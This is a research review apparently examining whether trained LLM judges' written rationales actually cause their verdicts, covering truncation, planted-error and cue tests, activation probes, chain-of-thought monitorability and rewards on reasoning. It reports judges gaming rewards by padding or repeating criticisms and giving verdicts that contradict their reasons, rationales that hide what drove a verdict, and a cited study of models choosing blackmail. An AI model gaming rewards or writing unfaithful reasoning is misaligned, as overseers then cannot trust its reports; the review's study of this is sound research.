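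Comparing judges that give only a verdict with judges that reason first offers another clue. A verdict that comes before its reasons can't benefit from them, so it should be roughly as accurate as a verdict with no reasons at all. Huang and colleagues' RewardBench results point in both directions:

| Model | Training | Accuracy with verdict alone | Accuracy with reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 68.8% | 58.8% |
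| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 77.4% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Imitation on HelpSteer2 pairs | 54.6% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Imitation on HelpSteer2 pairs | 83.5% | 79.8% |

After reinforcement learning, the same two models scored 84.1% and 85.3% when giving reasons before the verdict. Huang and colleagues didn't train a verdict-only judge this way, so it's unclear whether the written reasons were necessary for those scores.

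### What the order guarantees

Putting the reasons first guarantees only that they can change the verdict. The judge may still give a verdict that doesn't follow from them.

A small mismatch of this kind appears in a JudgeLRM output about the user who wants to win back an ex-boyfriend. In its reasoning, the 3B judge gives the polite refusal around 6 and the answer full of advertising maybe 3, but its official scores are 7 and 3. GPT-4's label was 8 and 4. JudgeLRM's reward would be 3.0 for scores of 6 and 3, and 3.8 for 7 and 3, which are closer to the label and further apart.

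The judge couldn't see the label, and a single mismatch may be chance. But because the reward has no term for agreement between the reasoning and the official scores, training on many pairs could lead a judge to report wider score gaps than its reasoning supports.

The wording of a rationale also does not show whether the reasons or the verdict came first. Chen and colleagues print a GPT-4 judgment that begins with the scores 9 and 1, followed by an explanation that concludes, "Therefore, Assistant 1 receives a score of 9." If the explanation were moved above the scores, it would look like the reasoning that produced them.

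### Do format rewards cause post-hoc reasons?

Format rewards may encourage formulaic rationales because a judge can often pick the better answer without writing anything, and the reward makes it write something anyway. Branch-and-Rethink partly fits this explanation. Without the format check, its judge skipped the reasoning and lost little accuracy, so some of the text it writes with the check may contribute little to its verdict.

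Even then, the format reward would not have changed how the judge decides. A judge that used to give an early verdict with no rationale would now give the same early verdict with one. Post-hoc rationales would become more common only because there were more rationales. Writing the required text can also help the judge detect a mistake, and the verdict reward reinforces any reasoning that does.

Neither the reward arithmetic nor the experiments support the stronger claim that format rewards make judges replace genuine reasoning with rationalization. Both kinds of text earn the same format reward, and none of the four teams tested whether the reasons became less faithful.

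The prompt influences the order more directly than a format reward does. JudgeLRM's prompt ends with the opening reasoning tag, so the judge starts inside the reasoning section before any reward applies. J1 writes its reasoning even without a format reward, most likely because its prompt asks for it.

DeepSeek-GRM relies on a penalty for drifting from the starting model instead of a format reward. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths and found the highest, 0.08, the most stable, which is twice the value in *DeepSeekMath*. Unlike a tag check, this penalty can preserve the starting model's stock phrases along with its format.

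### Templates learned from a teacher

Many judges learn to write rationales by imitation before reinforcement learning begins, and they can pick up a template at that stage. Chen and colleagues trained a judge on GPT-4's judgments, without reinforcement learning, and it copied the order of those judgments. For the two sets of notes on American history, it gave its scores first and its general remarks afterwards. It wrote that "the response" was repetitive, without saying which one, and that this was "why it didn't receive a perfect score".

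Imitation can also account for much of a judge's improvement in accuracy. Huang and colleagues first trained Think-J on 707 examples of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. This alone raised the Llama version's RewardBench accuracy from 68.8% to 76.5%, half of its total gain. Accuracy reached 80.8% with reinforcement learning alone and 84.1% when the examples came first. They credit the examples with helping the judge reason in a more structured way, so the structure of the finished judge's rationales may come more from DeepSeek-R1 than from the reward.

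Another of their methods deliberately trains the judge on post-hoc reasons. A helper model is given the verdict opposite to the judge's and writes reasons for it. Its text becomes an example to imitate if the judge was wrong, or to avoid if the judge was right. Judges trained this way reached 83.2% and 83.3% on RewardBench, close to the 84.1% and 85.3% from reinforcement learning. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a judge learned from reasons that came before a verdict.

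Rationales written to fit a known label don't necessarily teach a judge worse reasons. The Qwen-based RM-R1 judges were trained to imitate about 8,700 of them, while the DeepSeek-based judges skipped this stage. Yet in the survey by Lai and colleagues, the Qwen version had the lower rate of spurious correctness. The starting models differ, so the imitation stage may not be the cause. A judge could also learn from such examples which reasons to give without using those reasons to decide, so reasons that match the reference may still be unfaithful.

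## Tests of whether the verdict depends on the written reasons

To find out whether a judge's reasons affected its verdict, researchers change the rationale, or something else the judge reads, and check whether the verdict changes with it. The grape judgment can serve as the test case:

> Answer B recommends up to ten grapes a day, but grapes can cause kidney failure in dogs. Answer A warns of this and offers a safe substitute. Verdict: A.

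No published study appears to have cut, edited or swapped the rationales of J1, RM-R1 or the Reward Reasoning Model. Lai and colleagues checked whether RM-R1 and RRM-32B gave the same reasons as the reference, but not whether the models' reasons produced their verdicts. The closest evidence comes from general reasoning models and from judges that were not trained to judge with reinforcement learning.

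### Cutting the rationale short

In a truncation test, the researcher deletes the end of the rationale, or all of it, then adds the word "Verdict" and has the judge fill in the answer. If the judge gives the same verdict with no rationale left, it did not need to write one to reach that verdict, which is how a judge that had decided beforehand would behave.

A judge with faithful reasons would also keep its verdict on an easy pair when its rationale is truncated. Most language models have learned that grapes are dangerous to dogs, so a judge could use that fact to pick the better response immediately. The rationale would be unnecessary, but it would still give the real reason for the verdict. Truncation is more informative on pairs that the judge often gets wrong without a rationale.

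*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) truncates the reasoning of large reasoning models, keeping the first 75%, 50% or 25% and adding a cue that the model has enough information to answer. With the first 75%, the models still solved over 90% of the problems they had originally solved. With the first half, they solved about three quarters. Some wrong answers also became right.

The models may have done the necessary work early and spent the rest of the text checking it, so these figures don't show that they decided before they began to reason. The same figures from a judge would be even weaker evidence, because a judge has only two answers to choose from. A judge that had settled half of its pairs by the midpoint and guessed on the rest would match its final verdict on 75% of all pairs.

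A verdict that changes when the reasoning is truncated is also hard to interpret. *CRoS* (2026) points out that truncation removes information along with the reasoning, so the model may just be guessing. When the researchers rewarded models for answers that changed under truncation, the models tended to put less useful information into their reasoning. A model can earn this reward by guessing, because guesses change wherever the text is cut off.

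Forcing a verdict can also produce a preference that the judge would not otherwise have shown. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, read judges' verdicts from the probabilities of the first token, which in effect removes the whole rationale. When free to write a full response, three Qwen3 judges did not start with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. In a pool of 924 such pairs, swapping the order of the two answers changed the forced verdict on 89.7%, compared with 47.5% for the verdict that the judge gave after writing its response. The forced verdict on these pairs mostly went to whichever answer came first.

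Testing each pair in both orders would expose this problem, but checking accuracy might not. In seven of ten conditions, forcing the verdict changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Villuri and colleagues also looked at responses that started with a verdict. The judge rarely reversed that verdict, opening with one letter and then reasoning its way to the other on 0 to 5.5% of pairs.

A judge can be equally accurate with and without reasoning yet give different verdicts. In the experiment by Laddha and colleagues, Qwen3-4B was right about 88% of the time either way. If its errors fell on different questions, the two sets of verdicts could differ on almost a quarter of the questions. Some of those differences would be due to chance, because the model sampled its reasoned responses at random but gave its one-word verdicts deterministically.

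### Planting an error

Here the researcher changes "can cause kidney failure in dogs" to "are harmless to dogs" and has the judge continue from that point. If the judge still picks A, the written claim apparently had no effect.

However, the judge may have detected the error. If it writes "in fact, grapes are toxic" before picking A, it has used the text and corrected it, which is little evidence of post-hoc reasoning. It could also correct the error silently. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes two options for a model in this position, giving the correct answer or following the flawed reasoning to a wrong one. A judge that follows the flawed reasoning looks more faithful on this test but is less accurate.

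*CRoS* reports that models rewarded during training for changing their answers after planted errors explored fewer options and corrected themselves less. High sensitivity to such errors can therefore mean that a model has stopped checking its work.

Planted sentences may also have little effect because they don't fit the surrounding text. *Thought Branches* (2025) examines models in scenarios where they can blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Inserting sentences written by hand, taken from another model or taken from the same model in a different context barely changed what the models did, and the models often ignored or quickly overrode them. The effects were much larger when the model wrote the replacement sentence itself in the same context. For some kinds of sentence, blackmail or whistleblowing fell by as much as 100%. Sentences about self-preservation had little effect with either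 method, so a reason that looks important can have little influence on the decision.

For the grape judgment, the equivalent test would stop the judge after "Answer B recommends up to ten grapes a day, but" and have it continue from there many times. Some continuations would mention kidney failure and others would not. Because they all start from the same text, and so from the same internal state, a consistent difference in verdicts between the two groups would have to come from what the judge wrote next.

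Any such test needs a control, because verdicts can change even when nobody edits anything. Xu ran the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b through two hosting services with the same prompts and claims, choosing the most likely token each time. The verdicts differed on 62 of 279 claims (22%). If an edit changes 22% of verdicts, the changes may reflect only the usual variation.

### Swapping in the opposite rationale

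A stronger change is to replace the whole rationale with an argument for the other answer, such as "Answer B gives a clear daily limit and practical tips, while Answer A only tells the owner what to avoid." If the judge still picks A, the written reasons did not determine its verdict, although it may have picked A because the new argument was weak.

If the judge picks B, the text can determine the verdict. But the judge might defer to any argument placed in its own response, including one it would never have written. Using a rationale from another run in which the same judge chose B reduces this problem.

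The replacement rationale must also avoid naming a winner. If it ends with "so B is better", the judge can copy that conclusion into the verdict without using the reasons. Huang and colleagues use a helper model to write rationales for the opposite verdict as training examples for Think-J. Similar rationales could be used in this test if their conclusions were removed.

### What reasoning models suggest about trained judges

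A model trained by reinforcement learning on answers alone can still depend on its written reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removes one sentence of a model's reasoning at a time and checks whether the answer changes. By this measure, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was necessary 91–93% of the time on school mathematics, 83–84% on sorting news by topic and 40% on judging whether a text is positive or negative. The figure was 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on school mathematics and 1.4% for Grok-4 on the positive-or-negative task.

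The paper credits reinforcement learning for the strong results of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini. But these are finished models from different companies, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of training. The controlled comparison by Yu and colleagues is better evidence. On 19 of 40 tasks, answers depended less on the reasoning after training than before.

Judging probably resembles the positive-or-negative task more than mathematics, since a judge also has only two choices. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mattered least on that task, though part of the gap between the two tasks may come from guesses that happened to stay the same. Judges also compare code and mathematical solutions, where working through the problem is more likely to be necessary, so a single figure for judging would hide large differences between the pairs being judged.

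Yu and colleagues also checked whether the reasoning led to the answer by having a second model predict the answer from the question and the reasoning. This would be a poor test for a judge that opens with "Answer A is clearly better", because the second model could predict the verdict from that sentence, whatever had caused the verdict.

### Adding an irrelevant cue

A cue test changes something that should not affect the verdict, rather than editing the rationale. Suppose the researcher puts a meaningless "Verified" badge on Answer B. If the judge switches to B and praises its serving tips, the badge caused the switch and the rationale omits it. This is more direct evidence of an unfaithful rationale than an unchanged verdict after truncation, because the researcher knows one cause of the verdict and can check whether it appears in the rationale.

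The tips may still have affected the verdict, since the badge could have led the judge to view them more favourably. If the judge keeps choosing A, the pair may again be too easy, because the danger to the dog outweighs any badge.

Hints provide a similar test for reasoning models. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier research in which these models mentioned a hint in only 25–39% of the cases where they had demonstrably used it.

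Tapwal and colleagues ran cue tests on five judges, using a new dataset of 1,000 summaries of texts on business, literature, mathematics, science and technology. In most of the experiments, the judge compared two paraphrases by the same language model, so neither should have won. Two people each checked the pairs for 100 documents, and one called 94 of them ties and the other called 92.

The judges were general-purpose models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and none of them had learned to judge through reinforcement learning. Each judge worked under five conditions:

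- **Blind:** the summaries have no labels.
- **Truth:** Summary 1 has the label "LLM", for a language model, and Summary 2 has "TradML", for older extraction software. The paper treats these labels as correct, although in the paraphrase pairs a language model wrote both summaries.
- **Flip:** the two labels change places.
- **Placebo:** the summaries carry credible badges that contain no useful information.
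- **Reveal-After:** the judge gives a verdict under Flip, then receives the Truth labels and can revise it.

The researchers measure the effect on verdicts by taking the share of verdicts for the summary that the label favours and subtracting that summary's share under Blind. They also calculate the fraction of all movement that went towards the label. This fraction does not depend on the size of the shift, so it is 1.0 for both Mistral's shift of 45 percentage points under Truth and Qwen's shift of 29.

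The table shows how often each judge chose Summary 1 when it gave a direct verdict with a short explanation. The last column is the share of verdicts that changed when the Truth labels replaced the Flip labels.

| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo | Changed after reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% | 100% | 80% | 96% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 86% | 76% | 68% | 78% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76% |
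| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 75% | 75% | 23% | 83% |
| Zephyr-7B | 51% | 100% | 100% | 92% | 82% |

Adding labels clearly changed the verdicts, but the judges do not seem to have followed what the labels meant. If they had preferred "LLM", the Flip condition should have moved them towards Summary 2, but all five still favoured Summary 1. The paper describes this result as negligible anchoring in one place and strong anchoring in another. Either the labels made Summary 1 more attractive for a reason unrelated to their meaning, or the published counts don't match the description of the Flip condition.

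The results in the last column are also hard to explain as label-following. Mistral chose Summary 1 every time under Flip, and the Truth labels also favour Summary 1. If this test used the same pairs, the 76% of verdicts that changed must have moved away from the summary the new labels favoured. Being asked a second time may have prompted many of the revisions.

### Did the explanations follow the labels?

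To study the explanations separately from the verdicts, Tapwal and colleagues selected the pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict with and without the labels. They converted each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated

> explanation shift = (1 − cosine similarity) ÷ 2.

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so the shift runs from 0 to 1. The paper reports shifts of about 0.75 to 0.81 for all five judges and calls this substantial rewriting.

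Those figures are implausibly high. A shift of 0.75 requires a cosine similarity of −0.5, which would be highly unusual for two explanations of the same verdict on the same texts. In the same paper, experiments that altered the style of a summary produced shifts of only 0.08 to 0.28. The high figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, which the paper also defines.

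A second measure checks whether an explanation's embedding is closer to a description of the favoured label or to a description of the other one. The score is 1 for the favoured label, 0 for the other and 0.5 for neither. The averages were about 0.43 for Mistral, 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama, and 0.00 to 0.10 for Gemma, Qwen and Zephyr. The paper calls Mistral's and Llama's explanations the most label-aligned, but even theirs were closer to the other label's description more often than to the favoured label's. Without scores for explanations written under Blind, it isn't possible to tell whether the labels raised or lowered the averages.

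The direct prompt also requires the verdict before the explanation, so those explanations could not have influenced the verdicts.

In two further experiments, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text or gave it a more confident tone. With the direct prompt, verdicts shifted towards the altered summary by 4 to 11 percentage points. Between 30% and 55% of explanations echoed the padding, and 48% to 67% echoed the confident tone. Because these alterations change the summary itself, a judge could legitimately respond to them, but padding should count against a summary when conciseness matters.

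### Proof-Before-Preference

Tapwal and colleagues propose a procedure called Proof-Before-Preference to make verdicts depend on evidence. It has four steps:

1. The judge writes notes on each answer's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support them. It gives no verdict yet.
2. The notes become fixed, so the judge can't revise them later.
3. Using only these notes, the judge scores each answer from 0 to 5 on every criterion.
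4. The totals determine the ranking, and the judge justifies it by referring to the notes.

For the grape answers, the accuracy notes would include the quotation "up to ten a day" from Answer B, and B's accuracy score would then have to be consistent with it.

The researchers compared this procedure with a simpler, direct prompt that names the same four criteria but doesn't fix any notes. Since neither summary should win in most cases, the table shows the percentage of ties without labels and with the Truth labels. The direct prompt also allowed ties, but no judge gave one.

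| Judge | Criteria prompt, ties | Proof-Before-Preference, ties | Proof-Before-Preference, changed after reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 84.0 → 21.5 | 93.7 → 92.5 | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.4 → 19.8 | 92.4 → 92.0 | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 71.0 → 7.6 | 82.4 → 82.5 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.8 → 10.3 | 88.5 → 87.2 | 18% |
| Zephyr-7B | 73.5 → 12.8 | 89.7 → 89.5 | 15% |

Naming criteria did little to reduce the labels' influence on the judges. Under the criteria prompt, 76% to 82% of verdicts also changed after the reveal. Under Proof-Before-Preference, none of the Truth, Flip or Placebo labels changed the tie rate by more than 1.4 percentage points. Padding a summary or giving it a confident tone moved at most 2% of verdicts towards it.

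This stability may come partly from the scoring. Two similar summaries will often get identical whole-number scores, and a label then has to change a score by a full point to break the tie. On these pairs a tie was usually correct, so the procedure looks accurate as well as stable. In a separate test, the judges preferred a language model's summary to an extracted one in at least 97% of comparisons. The paper doesn't break those results down by procedure, so it is unclear how often Proof-Before-Preference would miss a real difference.

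Fixing the notes also doesn't guarantee they are unbiased. The printed prompts include the labels, so a label can influence which passages the judge quotes. The scoring prompt also repeats the summaries, and only an instruction tells the judge to rely on the notes. The paper reports no confidence intervals or repeated runs.

### Evidence that doesn't reach the verdict

Xu also had judges list evidence before giving a verdict, with weaker results. The judges had to decide whether the evidence supported a claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. In the two-stage version, the judge first sorted the evidence into items for and against the claim. It then received the claim, the evidence and its own list, and gave a verdict.

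On claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly took a side 29.3% of the time without the list and 18.0% with it. But it also called one-sided evidence conflicting more often, 20% of the time instead of 9%. In total, it wrongly took a side 17 fewer times and reported a false conflict 11 more times. With the list, Claude Sonnet 5's rate of wrongly taking a side fell from 30.2% to 22.1%, and gpt-oss-120b's fell from 48.3% to 38.9%, with no clear increase in false conflicts for either. Mistral Small 4's results did not clearly change.

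As with GPT-5.6 Terra, many of the remaining errors contradicted the judge's own list. Claude Sonnet 5 had listed opposing evidence for 23 of the 33 claims on which it still took a side. gpt-oss-120b had done so for 27 of 58 such claims, and Mistral Small 4 for 13 of 37.

In a separate experiment, Xu started a new conversation with the judges, without showing them their earlier verdicts, and asked whether the evidence contained material support and material refutation, with a quoted passage for each. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict on 29 of the 44 claims on which it had wrongly taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 28 of 45. On claims where these two judges had correctly taken a side, they reported a conflict only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively. The other two judges failed a check that Xu had set in advance, because they often missed conflicts they had reported in their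 own verdicts.

GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 could therefore usually find the conflict when asked about it directly. The question itself may have pointed them to it, so this doesn't show that they had detected it when they gave the original verdict. These judges are general models running with little or no private reasoning, so the result may not hold for a judge trained to reason first.

### Why the verdict word comes too late

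Looking at the probability of the verdict word might make a second question unnecessary. If a judge wrote "supports" with a probability of 0.6 and "conflicting" had a probability of 0.3, the decision was apparently still open.

Xu tried this with gpt-oss-120b. In the first attempt, the judge had to answer with a single letter, but the most likely alternatives to that letter were punctuation and fragments of text rather than the other verdicts. In the second, the judge used its normal format, and its reasoning had already settled the label. On the 57 claims where the judge wrongly took a side, "conflicting" was not among the 20 most likely next tokens.

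The verdict word only repeats the conclusion of the reasoning, so its probabilities can't show whether the judge had reached that conclusion before it began writing or only reached it in the last sentence. They also can't show that the judge never considered the alternative.

### Measurements inside the model

*Opening LLM Judges* looks for the decision in a judge's activations. A language model computes each token by passing information through a stack of layers. For 41 judges, the researchers copied activations from a different run into one layer at a time and checked whether the verdict changed. The verdict first flipped at a median of 58% of the way through the layers, or around layer 23 in a 40-layer model.

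The researchers could read the final verdict directly from the activations only later, at a median of about 0.91 of the model's depth. In 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements, editing changed the verdict at an earlier layer than where the verdict became readable. When judges scored single answers against a rubric, the decision formed at 0.9 to 1.0 of the depth.

The figure of 0.58 is a depth in the network, measured at the step where the verdict is due, so it does not mean that the judge decides 58% of the way through its rationale. A judge that writes a 100-token rationale passes through all its layers for each of those tokens, and again for the verdict. The depth could therefore be the same whether the judge settled on A in the first sentence of its rationale or in the last.

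The same paper trains probes on human preferences. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better on the surface, the judges' verdicts matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time. A probe on the same judges' activations reached 84.6%, or 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features. The probe was trained to predict what people preferred, so its accuracy doesn't show that the judge had reached a different verdict from the one it gave. The researchers establish that a probe can decode the information and that editing activations can change the verdict, but they distinguish both findings from evidence that the judge actually used the information, which they don't establish.

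Their edits also located internal pathways that carry position and length bias, and switched them off.

To find out whether a judge decides before it writes, researchers would have to read its activations before the rationale begins. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* does this for general models and finds that, on some reasoning tasks, a simple probe can predict the final answer from activations recorded before any reasoning. The paper calls this a pre-committed answer. *Committed Before Reasoning* treats it as established that answers can be predicted this early. A study of judges would still have to compare these early predictions with the final verdicts on hard pairs.

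The closest result for judges comes from *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), which used probes on activations from before the verdict to predict whether the verdict would change when the answers swapped places. The probes worked on four judges, and those trained on JudgeBench also worked on the MT-Bench benchmark without adjustment. They predict how unstable a verdict is, not which answer will win, and the researchers don't claim that the judges use the signal. No published probe study appears to compare a judge before and after training on verdicts alone.

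Stronger models may also depend less on written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies how well models reason without written steps and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. Models that predicted text better after initial training also reasoned better without written steps, and some architecture changes improved this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over their written reasoning.

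For judges, this suggests that the starting model matters as well as the reward. A judge built on a stronger model might compare two answers correctly without writing a rationale, so its verdicts could depend less on the rationale it writes even if verdict-only training had no effect. OpenAI describes both abilities as imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model through its reasoning, and a judge that can reason without writing may still use what it writes.

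## Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

Three teams have trained judges with rewards that depend on the rationale as well as the verdict, and each also trained a verdict-only judge for comparison. In all three, a grader (another language model) compares the judge's reasons with those that people or a stronger model gave for the same pair.

### Three formulas

Wang and colleagues multiply two scores:

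> reward = verdict score × average precision

The verdict score is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Average precision depends on how many of the experts' points the judge makes and how high in its list they come. For each reason that matches an expert's point, the program calculates what share of the reasons up to and including it are matches. It adds up these shares and divides the total by the number of expert points.

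Suppose the experts made two points about the grape answers: B's advice is dangerous, and B adds an unwanted list. A judge that names the danger first, a stock phrase second and the list third scores (1/1 + 2/3) ÷ 2, or 0.83. If it swaps the danger and the stock phrase, it scores 0.58. If its verdict is wrong, it scores 0 whatever reasons it gives.

R-Align, the method of Lai and colleagues, is all or nothing:

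> reward = 1 if the verdict is correct and the grader accepts the rationale, otherwise 0

The grader compares the rationale with a reference, as in the test for spurious correctness. Gemini 3 Pro was too expensive to run on every training output, so Lai and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, whose judgments matched Gemini's fairly well (F1 of 0.84 to 0.91, depending on the benchmark).

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* instead adds a bonus to the verdict reward:

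> reward = 1 + λ × match if the verdict is correct, 0 if it is wrong, −1 if the format is invalid

The match is 1 if the F1 score between the judge's main arguments and those of human reviewers exceeds 0.5, and 0 otherwise. F1 combines recall (the share of the human arguments that the judge makes) with precision (the share of the judge's arguments that the humans also made). The weight λ lies between 0 and 1.

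The table applies these rewards to the earlier group of eight outputs, assuming that the careful rationales have an average precision of 0.8 and satisfy the other two graders, that the generic ones match nothing, and that λ is 0.5. It uses GRPO throughout, although Lai and colleagues trained with PPO.

| Outputs | Verdict only | Average precision | R-Align | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 careful, correct | +0.58 | +1.29 | +1.29 | +0.96 |
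| 3 generic, correct | +0.58 | −0.77 | −0.77 | +0.11 |
| 2 wrong | −1.73 | −0.77 | −0.77 | −1.61 |

Under the first two designs, a correct verdict with stock phrases earns the same reward as a wrong verdict. If a judge picks the right answer in a hard pair but never gives the experts' reasons, every output earns 0 and the judge learns nothing from the pair. With the bonus, the judge still gets credit for the correct verdict.

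All three rewards have an advantage over a verdict-only reward on easy pairs. When all eight verdicts are correct, a verdict-only reward produces no update, but these rewards still score the careful outputs higher than the generic ones.

### Pairs without human comments

Most preference data consists of labels without explanations. In the main experiment with the bonus, only 36,255 of 164,062 training pairs came with human critiques. When the researchers gave the bonus on pairs with critiques and an ordinary verdict reward on the rest, the judge did worse than with verdict rewards on every pair. They blame the conflict between the two reward signals.

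To solve this, they trained a second model to predict the reward from the question, the answers and the judge's critique. At each training step, they first updated this model on the judge's latest outputs for pairs with human critiques, then used its predictions for the other pairs. When they kept the second model frozen, its accuracy declined as the judge's writing changed.

Asking a grader directly whether a critique is correct worked badly. On the 49 critiques that annotators had checked, GPT-5 mini was right 49% of the time this way and 86% of the time when it compared the critique's main arguments with a human's. The human comments evidently supply information that the grader can't easily work out itself.

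Lai and colleagues filled the gap with reference rationales from Gemini 3 Pro, which was given the correct label for most pairs. *JPO* (2026), a study of models that predict criminal judgments, shows a risk of this approach. A teacher model given the correct outcome wrote explanations that worked backwards from it. Prompting the teacher to reason forwards improved the student model's sentence predictions and made the student respond better when legal experts changed a decisive fact. In R-Align, the judge doesn't imitate the references, so it needn't copy their order. But if a reference gives the wrong reason, R-Align rewards the judge for giving it too.

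### Results compared with verdict-only training

The table shows verdict accuracy.

| Judge | Benchmark | Verdict-only reward | Reasons also rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 14B | RM-Bench | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| Wang and colleagues, 14B | JudgeBench | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, 30B | RM-Bench | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, 30B | JudgeBench | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| R-Align, 8B | HelpSteer3 | 72.9% | 73.1% |
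| R-Align, 8B | RewardBench2 | 89.2% | 89.8% |
| R-Align, 8B | PPE Preference | 63.7% | 63.6% |
| R-Align, 14B | HelpSteer3 | 75.5% | 76.3% |
| R-Align, 14B | RewardBench2 | 88.1% | 92.0% |
| R-Align, 14B | PPE Preference | 65.7% | 65.7% |
| Bonus, 7B | Average of seven | 61.6% | 63.4% |

Rewarding the reasons did not reduce accuracy, and it improved accuracy a lot on JudgeBench. The 14B judge got about 32 more of the 350 pairs right. The differences between J1's training runs that looked like noise were smaller than this.

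The rationales changed more than the verdicts did. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 rose from 25.1% before training to 37.2% after it, whereas verdict-only training lowered it to 21.1%. Of the judge's reasons, 98.7% were grounded in evidence, and one-sided praise fell to 0.05%, compared with 62.0% for the verdict-only judge. The test and the training used different graders, so the judge had not merely learned one grader's quirks.

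On creative writing, however, rationale consistency was 25.3%, well above the verdict-only judge's 16.8% but barely above the starting model's 23.9%. The training comments came from HelpSteer3, so part of the 12-point gain on HelpSteer3 may come from learning what its experts tend to mention.

R-Align reduced the 14B judge's spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 to 29.2%, compared with 46.9% for the verdict-only judge and 40.0% before training. It also beat both of these baselines on RewardBench2 and PPE Preference. The 8B judge improved less on HelpSteer3, from 44.6% with verdict-only training to 34.6% with R-Align. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references for both training and testing, so these figures may partly measure how well the judge learned to match Gemini's reasons.

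### How judges exploited the rewards

Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the reasons alone, so the verdict had no effect on the reward. The judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

A milder version of the same problem appeared in the original tests of the bonus. When judges received the bonus for good critiques even if the verdict was wrong, average accuracy fell from 63.4% to 62.8%, and late in training the critiques stopped improving or got worse. A smaller experiment used the second model's predicted reward without checking the verdict. A judge built on Qwen did slightly better this way, but one built on Llama fell from 52.0% to 35.6% on RewardBench2.

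Measuring similarity by recall caused a different failure. On the 49 checked critiques, recall had been the most accurate method, at 94% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader. But once recall became a training reward, the judge learned to write far too many criticisms, and its benchmark results got worse. The researchers therefore chose F1, which also accounts for precision. If reviewers made two arguments about the grape answers, a judge that lists ten criticisms, including both of those, has a recall of 100% but a precision of only 20%, which gives an F1 of 0.33 and no bonus.

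In longer training runs, the judge also learned to exploit F1. It repeated identical criticisms, its outputs became extremely long, and its reward for reasons rose while its reward for verdicts fell. The grader apparently failed to recognise the repetitions as a single argument. The researchers changed the grader's instructions so that it checks for repetition first and gives a score of zero if it finds any.

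Average precision has a weakness similar to recall's. An irrelevant reason lowers the score only if a matching reason comes after it, so adding reasons to the end of the list usually doesn't lower the score and may raise it if one matches. Wang and colleagues did not limit the length of the list during training. They don't report that the judge padded its lists, and doing so would not raise its test score because the test fixed the number of reasons.

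### Training other models with these judges

A judge with poor reasons may still be good enough for a benchmark, but training another model on its verdicts is a more demanding test. Lai and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B using two judges with almost the same accuracy, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. In each comparison, the model received +1 if the judge preferred its answer to a fixed reference answer and −1 otherwise. Rewards rose steadily for both copies. The copy trained by Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained by RRM-32B collapsed.

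Lai and colleagues attribute the collapse to RRM-32B's higher spurious correctness, which they think let the model exploit superficial cues. The two judges differ in many other ways, though, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

They also found that the share of pairs with both a correct verdict and matching reasons predicted how well a judge would train other models. On HelpSteer3, the correlation was 0.95, compared with 0.37 for accuracy alone. But much of that difference depends on one judge, RRM-32B. For the six other judges with published figures, the correlations are about 0.90 and 0.81, so accuracy was also a good predictor among them.

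Their comparison of training rewards is more informative. Each row of the table shows Qwen3-8B after training with a different judge. The average covers eight benchmarks. Arena Hard v2 consists of difficult user requests, and a language model compares the answers with those of a baseline model.

| Judge used for training | Average | AIME 2025 | Arena Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 | 67.6 | 26.5 |
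| Qwen3-8B, untrained as a judge | 58.1 | 64.8 | 46.6 |
| 8B, verdict-only | 57.6 | 58.3 | 53.1 |
| 8B, R-Align | 59.7 | 64.2 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained as a judge | 59.1 | 64.1 | 51.0 |
| 14B, verdict-only | 59.4 | 64.8 | 55.9 |
| 14B, R-Align | 61.7 | 67.2 | 60.2 |

At both sizes, the R-Align judge produced the best model on average. The 8B verdict-only judge produced a slightly worse model than the same judge did without any training as a judge, mostly because of a large loss in mathematics that R-Align avoided. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, however, the model trained by the 8B R-Align judge scored 26.9, down from 32.0 before training and below the 30.3 of the model trained by the verdict-only judge.

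Wang and colleagues report similar gains on Arena Hard v2. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with their judge scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% with the verdict-only judge. On the hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals. They suggest that creative requests often include conditions, such as a word limit, that a judge has to check properly.

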